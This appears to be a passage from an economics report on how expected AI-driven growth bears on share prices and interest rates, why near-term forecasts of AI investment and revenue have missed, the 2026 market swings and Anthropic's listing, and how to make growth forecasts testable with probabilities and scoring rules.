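| After, γ = 1, for a company that gains nothing from AI | 2% | 15% | $7.70 |

When γ is 1, the required return rises exactly as much as growth, so share prices don't change. When γ is 2, the prospect of explosive growth makes share prices fall by more than half. Ten years of fast growth would move prices in the same direction as permanent fast growth, but by less. Chow and colleagues add that fear of extinction would also lower share prices, so they prefer bond yields as a guide to what investors expect.

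Wachter and Wachter use the same formula in reverse to estimate growth after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06 percent of share prices. Wachter and Wachter estimate the required return at about 8 percent by adding the 2.7 percent real yield on 30-year bonds to an assumed equity premium, the extra return for the risk of shares, of 5 percent. Dividends then have to grow by about 7 percent a year in the long run to justify the prices.

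That estimate depends heavily on the assumed premium, which nobody can observe directly. If investors require a premium of only 3 percent, the same share prices imply dividend growth of 4.6 percent. High share prices can therefore mean that investors expect fast growth or that they don't worry much about risk. Wachter and Wachter also attribute all 7 points of growth to AI and calculate that this requires a 4 percent chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump.

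They then calculate how these jumps would affect returns. The table shows their results for investors with moderately high aversion to risk.

| | Real return on safe bonds | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| AI's share of output after no further jumps by 2030 | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| AI's share of output after two further jumps by 2030 | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

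When AI is the whole economy, jumps add an average of about 3.7 percentage points to annual growth, but the safe rate rises by only about half a point. Most years have no jump, and people save more because they can't count on one, which limits the rise. The equity premium rises by about 3 points because shares pay best after a jump, when people are already rich and extra money matters least to them. The yield on US government bonds could rise by less than the safe rate because faster growth would make the government less likely to default. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise.

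In the last row, the sum of the safe rate and the premium rises by about 3.7 points, the same as growth, so the value of a claim on everything people consume doesn't change relative to current consumption. This result depends on an assumption equivalent to setting γ to 1 in the simple interest-rate formula. Under that assumption, news of faster growth would leave the overall level of share prices unchanged, and investors would benefit only later, as the growth arrived.

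## Why near-term forecasts of AI investment and returns fail

Share prices and interest rates depend on what investors expect over decades, but companies building AI also have to predict the next year or two. Since 2023, forecasts of their spending and revenue have mostly been too low, while some predictions of economic growth by specific dates look far too high.

### The record since 2023

| Forecast | Outcome |
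|---|---|
| Start of 2024: the largest technology companies' capital spending will grow about 20% that year | 51% |
| Start of 2025: it will grow about 20% again | 69% |
| First half of 2026: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend $690bn in 2026 | Plans of $720–740bn by early November |
| 2026: Microsoft will spend more than $50bn in the quarter to September | $45.2bn |
| September 2024: OpenAI's revenue will be $11.6bn in 2025 | $13.1bn |
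| December 2025: Anthropic's revenue will be $20–50bn in 2026 | $33.1bn in the first nine months |
| December 2025: US growth will reach double digits within 12 to 18 months | 2.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

Goldman Sachs compiled the analysts' forecasts for 2024 and 2025. The outcomes beside them cover the five largest spenders. The latest 2026 spending figures come from *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026). OpenAI's forecast comes from documents that The New York Times reviewed, and its 2025 revenue figure comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

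Analysts underestimated spending two years running. The mistake was reasonable, because large companies rarely increase their spending by half twice in a row. Microsoft, by contrast, spent less than it had planned because its suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. A shortfall in spending therefore isn't always a sign of weak demand.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years when its head, Dario Amodei, forecast its 2026 revenue. According to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*, he said it would be "really dumb" to extrapolate to $100 billion, and gave a range of $20 billion to $50 billion. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The year's total will exceed $50 billion if revenue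 in the fourth quarter is at least 1 percent higher than in the third.

The range may have referred to annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The Decoder reports Amodei's figure for 2025 as $9 billion to $10 billion, while Anthropic's accounts show $4.6 billion for that year. Both figures can be right if Amodei's is the annualised rate at the end of the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $50 billion in the third quarter, when it was $67 billion. The extrapolation that Amodei rejected has so far been more accurate than the range. But quarterly growth fell from 147 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. At 45 percent a quarter, revenue grows 4.4-fold in a year instead of tenfold.

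Critics have warned since 2023 that AI revenue is too small to pay for the data centres. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital estimated the revenue required by doubling Nvidia's annual chip sales to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubling the result to allow a 50 percent margin for the companies using it. His estimate was $200 billion in September 2023 and $600 billion in June 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned less than $18 billion in 2025, far below the required amount, but companies still increased their spending by 69 percent that year. Cahn's method estimates how much revenue the investment eventually needs, but can't predict when investors will stop waiting for it.

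Gartner published a larger version in October 2026, which Yardeni (2026) cites in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. Gartner estimates that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns, but projects only $3.6 trillion. The projection is sensitive to the growth rate. If revenue were $300 billion in 2026, growth of 45 percent a year would produce about $3.6 trillion over the five years to 2030, and growth of 94 percent would produce $8.5 trillion. Anthropic's revenue has grown by more than 94 percent a year, but the whole industry would have to sustain 94 percent growth until its revenue reached about $4 trillion a year.

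In December 2025, Musk predicted that double-digit growth would arrive by June 2027 at the latest. By September 2026, he was guessing that AI would raise US growth from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027, "maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). That is still well above mainstream forecasts, but less than half of the 10 percent needed for double-digit growth.

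### Paying for capacity before demand arrives

Suppose a company has revenue of 100 this year and expects it to triple every year. Data centres take up to two years to build, so the company commits now to enough capacity to serve the 900 of revenue it expects in year two, at a cost of 600 that year. In the table, it keeps the same capacity at the same cost in year three.

| What happens to demand | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Profit in year 2 |
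|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year, as expected | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 300 |
| Triples every year, but starts a year late | 100 | 300 | 900 | −300 |
| Quadruples every year | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 300, with 700 of demand unserved |

In the second row, the company was wrong only about the starting date. It still has to find 300 from savings or lenders in year two, which is three times what it earns today. If it can, the profit of 300 in year three makes up the loss, apart from interest. If it can't, it fails a year before its forecast comes true, and whoever buys the capacity earns the profit, as the buyers of bankrupt fibre networks did. In the last row, the company was too cautious and may lose the customers it can't serve to a rival.

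Each unit of capacity costs 1 and brings in 1.5 if customers use it, so an extra unit is worth buying only if the chance that customers will use it is above 1/1.5, or two thirds. Suppose the company thinks demand in year two is equally likely to be 300, 900 or 1,600. If it builds for 300, it earns 100 whatever happens. If it builds for 900, it also earns 100 on average, but with a one-in-three chance of losing 300. A cautious company would build for 300, even though expected demand is 933. Its spending would then be a poor guide to how much growth it expects.

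Amodei described this dilemma in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion, so two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare for that, the company would have to order computing worth $1 trillion a year in advance, probably for five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The company would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

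Amodei was much more confident about the technology than about the revenue. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably arrive within one to three years, and was at least 95 percent sure it would arrive within ten. But he thought trillions of dollars in revenue could follow one or two years later, or at a stretch five. Patel objected that anyone who expected such AI so soon should buy far more computing power, since the AI could start its own companies if existing ones were slow to use it. Amodei replied that the extra gain from spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion wasn't worth the risk of bankruptcy.

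The interview also gives a simple model of why AI companies' profits are so hard to predict. A company buys $100 billion of computing a year and plans to use half to serve customers, which would bring in $150 billion, and half for research. If demand is as expected, it makes a profit of $50 billion. At the same revenue per dollar of computing, demand of $90 billion would mean a loss of $10 billion but leave $70 billion of computing for research. Demand of $210 billion would bring a profit of $110 billion but leave only $30 billion of computing for research. Profit in any year therefore depends mainly on whether the company over- or underestimated demand when it ordered computing, and is a poor guide to how good its technology is.

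Anthropic's results since then fit this model. Its operating margin, excluding items such as staff share awards, was −13 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 19 percent in the second, when revenue more than doubled, and 11 percent in the third, when growth slowed.

Anthropic has also signed seven contracts for computing worth $630 billion, Tully reports, of which $441 billion, or 70 percent, is non-cancellable. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at about $800 billion. If the non-cancellable payments were spread evenly over five years, they would come to $88 billion a year, more than the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and has since raised another $81 billion, so it could survive a delay that would bankrupt the company in the example, though not an indefinite one.

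### Chips, power and loans

The timing problem is worse when the asset wears out quickly. A railway that opened before there was enough demand could still serve customers who came later, but chips lose value in the meantime. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that bring in $25 billion a year after running costs. If they last six years, they bring in $150 billion, which is a profit of about $8 billion a year once the purchase price is spread over those years. If they last three years, they bring in $75 billion, which is a loss of about $8 billion a year. If the chips last three years but the company's accounts assume six, the company will report profits until it has to write off the chips early.

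About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter went to short-lived assets such as processors. Nobody knows how long the current chips will be worth running, because that depends on how good their successors are and what customers will pay. The rapid fall in the price of AI answers reduces the revenue from each chip, unless the chip can produce far more answers or customers want better ones. Software improvements help because they speed up old chips too. Shortages can also extend a chip's useful life, because older chips keep their value when buyers can't get new ones. Sterling reports that Nvidia's finance chief described memory prices as "extreme", and that the International Energy Agency expects high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

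Power shortages also cause delays. Morgan Stanley estimates that US data centres will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, according to Sterling. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment before it could put the equipment to final use, with another $3 billion a month to follow. If the equipment lasts three years, each month in storage uses up almost 3 percent of its life. Amazon says that keeping hardware near its sites is routine, and it hasn't disclosed how long the equipment stays in storage.

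Delays in building computing capacity also hurt the companies that planned to rent it. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that if capacity came late, Anthropic would have to limit use, turn away new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere, possibly at a higher price. Its revenue could then fall short of a forecast even if demand was as strong as expected.

Lenders can end a boom before customers do. In October 2026 the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar, according to Yardeni. If a five-year bond that pays 9 percent interest falls to 80 cents, a buyer earns about 15 percent a year, and the company would have to offer new lenders a similar return. A data centre that would return 12 percent is worth building with loans at 9 percent but not at 15. Lenders' pessimism can therefore be partly self-fulfilling,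 because costlier loans lead to less construction and fewer orders for suppliers.

Some AI companies' customers and suppliers are also their shareholders, which makes revenue harder to interpret. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and a major shareholder, about 81 percent of its cost of revenue in 2025. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which then spends it all on the cloud company's computing. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid anything yet. If the laboratory later fails, the cloud company loses a customer and an investment at the same time.

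Such deals are less worrying when the laboratory has many customers of its own. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying at a rate of more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. But according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), the company's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI.

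### The market swings of 2026

Chinese AI shares fell first. By late October the STAR 50, a Shanghai index with many technology companies, was about 40 percent below its midyear peak, while American companies were raising their spending plans.

On 5 November, after American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, Nvidia 9.3 percent and the chipmaker AMD 17.3 percent (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Limits on construction would hurt companies that sell chips and power equipment, but they could help the owners of existing data centres by keeping capacity scarce. A forecaster who had predicted the election result would still have had to work out which companies it would hurt.

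By 11 November the market had recovered almost all of that loss, and CoreWeave's shares had jumped 24.7 percent, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*. Prices then fell again, to seven-month lows on 19 November. By 1 December the S&P 500 had recovered from more than 11 percent below its October record to 5.3 percent below it. Nvidia's shares had almost halved and then recovered to about 34 percent below their peak. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to doubts that AI will produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. It attributes part of the recovery to an event no theory of economic growth could have predicted, the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned earlier in November.

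Meanwhile, companies kept buying equipment. South Korea's exports more than doubled from a year earlier to a record in November, largely because of demand for chips. Productivity data released on 5 November were also better than economists had expected.

Small changes in long-run expectations can cause falls of this size. By the dividend formula, the required return minus dividend growth equals dividends as a share of prices, which was 1.06 percent for the S&P 500 in May 2026. A 4.4 percent fall in prices raises that share to 1.11 percent, so investors needed only to lower their forecast of long-run growth, or raise their required return, by 0.05 percentage points. Even the fall of more than 11 percent required a change of only about 0.13 points. Nobody can estimate long-run growth that precisely, so even an excellent growth forecast is almost useless for predicting next month's share prices.

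Anthropic's listing shows how quickly estimates of a company's value can change. Anthropic wrote in a notice about its draft prospectus that the offering would depend on market conditions. The offering went ahead on the day US indexes hit seven-month lows and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

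| Date in 2026 | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| May, private funding round | $965bn |
| Late October, value that Tully reported investors anticipated | $1.8–2.0tn |
| 18 November, at the offer price of $83 a share | About $1.5tn |
| 19 November, at the first day's close of about $97 | About $1.75tn |

The May and 18 November values come from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and the closing price comes from Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The offer price was above the company's planned range of $70 to $78 but implied a lower valuation than investors had anticipated three weeks earlier, so the press could describe it as a success or a disappointment.

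A delay costs shareholders money even if the company survives it. Suppose investors pay $1.5 trillion for a company and expect it to earn $156 billion a year by 2036. At 25 times profit, it would then be worth $3.9 trillion, a return of 10 percent a year. If the same profit arrives in 2041 instead, the return falls to 6.6 percent. Investors who could have earned 8 percent elsewhere would have done better there, even though they were right about how large the company would become.

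Anthropic's prospectus, which Nolan and Tully both summarise, gives several answers to whether the company made money in the first half of 2026.

| Measure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7bn |
| Operating result | −$0.7bn |
| Adjusted operating result, before share awards and non-cash donations | +$1.6bn |
| Cash from operations | +$3.9bn |

Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules count that gain as a loss for Anthropic, so the net loss mostly reflects investors' optimism. Cash flow better shows whether customers' payments cover running costs, but it leaves out most of the cost of the computing Anthropic has promised to buy in later years. Someone who predicted in 2025 that Anthropic would be profitable by mid-2026 was right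 on two of these measures and wrong on the other two.

### When "non-linear" excuses every miss

If a forecast allows growth to stall, surge or reverse, its supporters can explain away any outcome. They can call slow growth the flat part of the curve, a crash the usual end of a boom, and a good quarter the start of the acceleration. This objection is serious because growth theory implies that ordinary growth today is weak evidence against an explosion later. But sceptics can make the same mistake. If they warn that the bubble will burst but give no date, another year of rising spending doesn't prove them wrong, and they can claim any large fall in share prices as confirmation.

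A vague forecast becomes testable once it includes probabilities. Suppose one person says that each of the next three years has an equal chance of a boom, ordinary growth or a slump. Another gives ordinary growth an 80 percent chance each year. If all three years turn out ordinary, the second person assigned 2.4 times as much probability to each year's outcome, and about 14 times as much to all three together. Anyone who trusted them equally at the start should now strongly prefer the second. The first person can still call the path non-linear, but has lost credibility by giving every outcome the same chance.

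Scenarios without probabilities are useful for planning, but no outcome could show that they were wrong. Federal Reserve staff are modelling three, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026): a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that lowers share prices. All three could happen one after another.

Dates and definitions matter as much as probabilities. The last column of the table gives versions of some claims that could clearly fail.

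| Claim | What it leaves open | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: US growth of about 4% in 2027 | Which measure of growth, and how far it could miss | Real GDP in the fourth quarter of 2027 will be 3.5% to 5% above a year earlier, by the first official estimate |
| Amodei: trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 | Which companies count, and whether the figure is annualised | AI developers' sales to customers they have no stake in will total at least $2tn in 2029 |
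| Critics: revenue can't support the spending | When spending will fall | The five largest companies will spend less in 2028 than in 2027 |
| AI will transform the economy, but not smoothly | Almost everything | US output per hour will grow at least 4% a year from 2030 to 2035, with a 40% chance |

Musk's claim needs the most care, because growth already reached an annual rate of 4.3 percent in one quarter of 2026, and officials have revised growth in recent quarters by up to 1.2 percentage points. Amodei's is easier to test than most. He told Patel in their interview that even if AI spread slowly, he could see the trillions taking until 2030 at the latest, so slow adoption wouldn't excuse a miss.

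A range also needs a probability, such as 80 percent, so that people can check whether about eight in ten of a forecaster's ranges contain the outcome. Forecasters could pass that test by giving absurdly wide ranges, so a common scoring rule also penalises width. For an 80 percent range, where a lower score is better,

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

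Amodei gave no probability for the range of $20 billion to $50 billion, but suppose it was 80 percent. If Anthropic's revenue grows another 45 percent in the fourth quarter, the year's total will be about $57.5 billion. The range will then score 105, which is 30 for its width plus a penalty of 75 for missing the total. A range of $10 billion to $100 billion would score 90, which is better because lower scores are better. If revenue instead comes to exactly $50 billion, the narrower range will score 30 and the wider one would still score 90. Under this rule, forecasters benefit from being precise only when they have good reason to be.

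Conditional forecasts help show where a forecast went wrong. Someone might give a 50 percent chance that AI can do almost any five-day software job by the end of 2028, and a 70 percent chance that, if so, AI developers' revenue will exceed $1 trillion in 2031. If AI can do those jobs by then but revenue falls short, the mistake was probably about adoption or prices. If it can't, only the first forecast can be scored. Forecasters therefore need to publish both, because otherwise they could avoid being scored by choosing conditions that never occur.

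Forecasters should decide in advance how long a delay they will accept. Someone who expects revenue to follow capable AI by one to five years can reasonably dismiss weak revenue in the second year, but not in the sixth. If they extend the limit once they reach it, they have made a new forecast, and the old one should still count as a miss.
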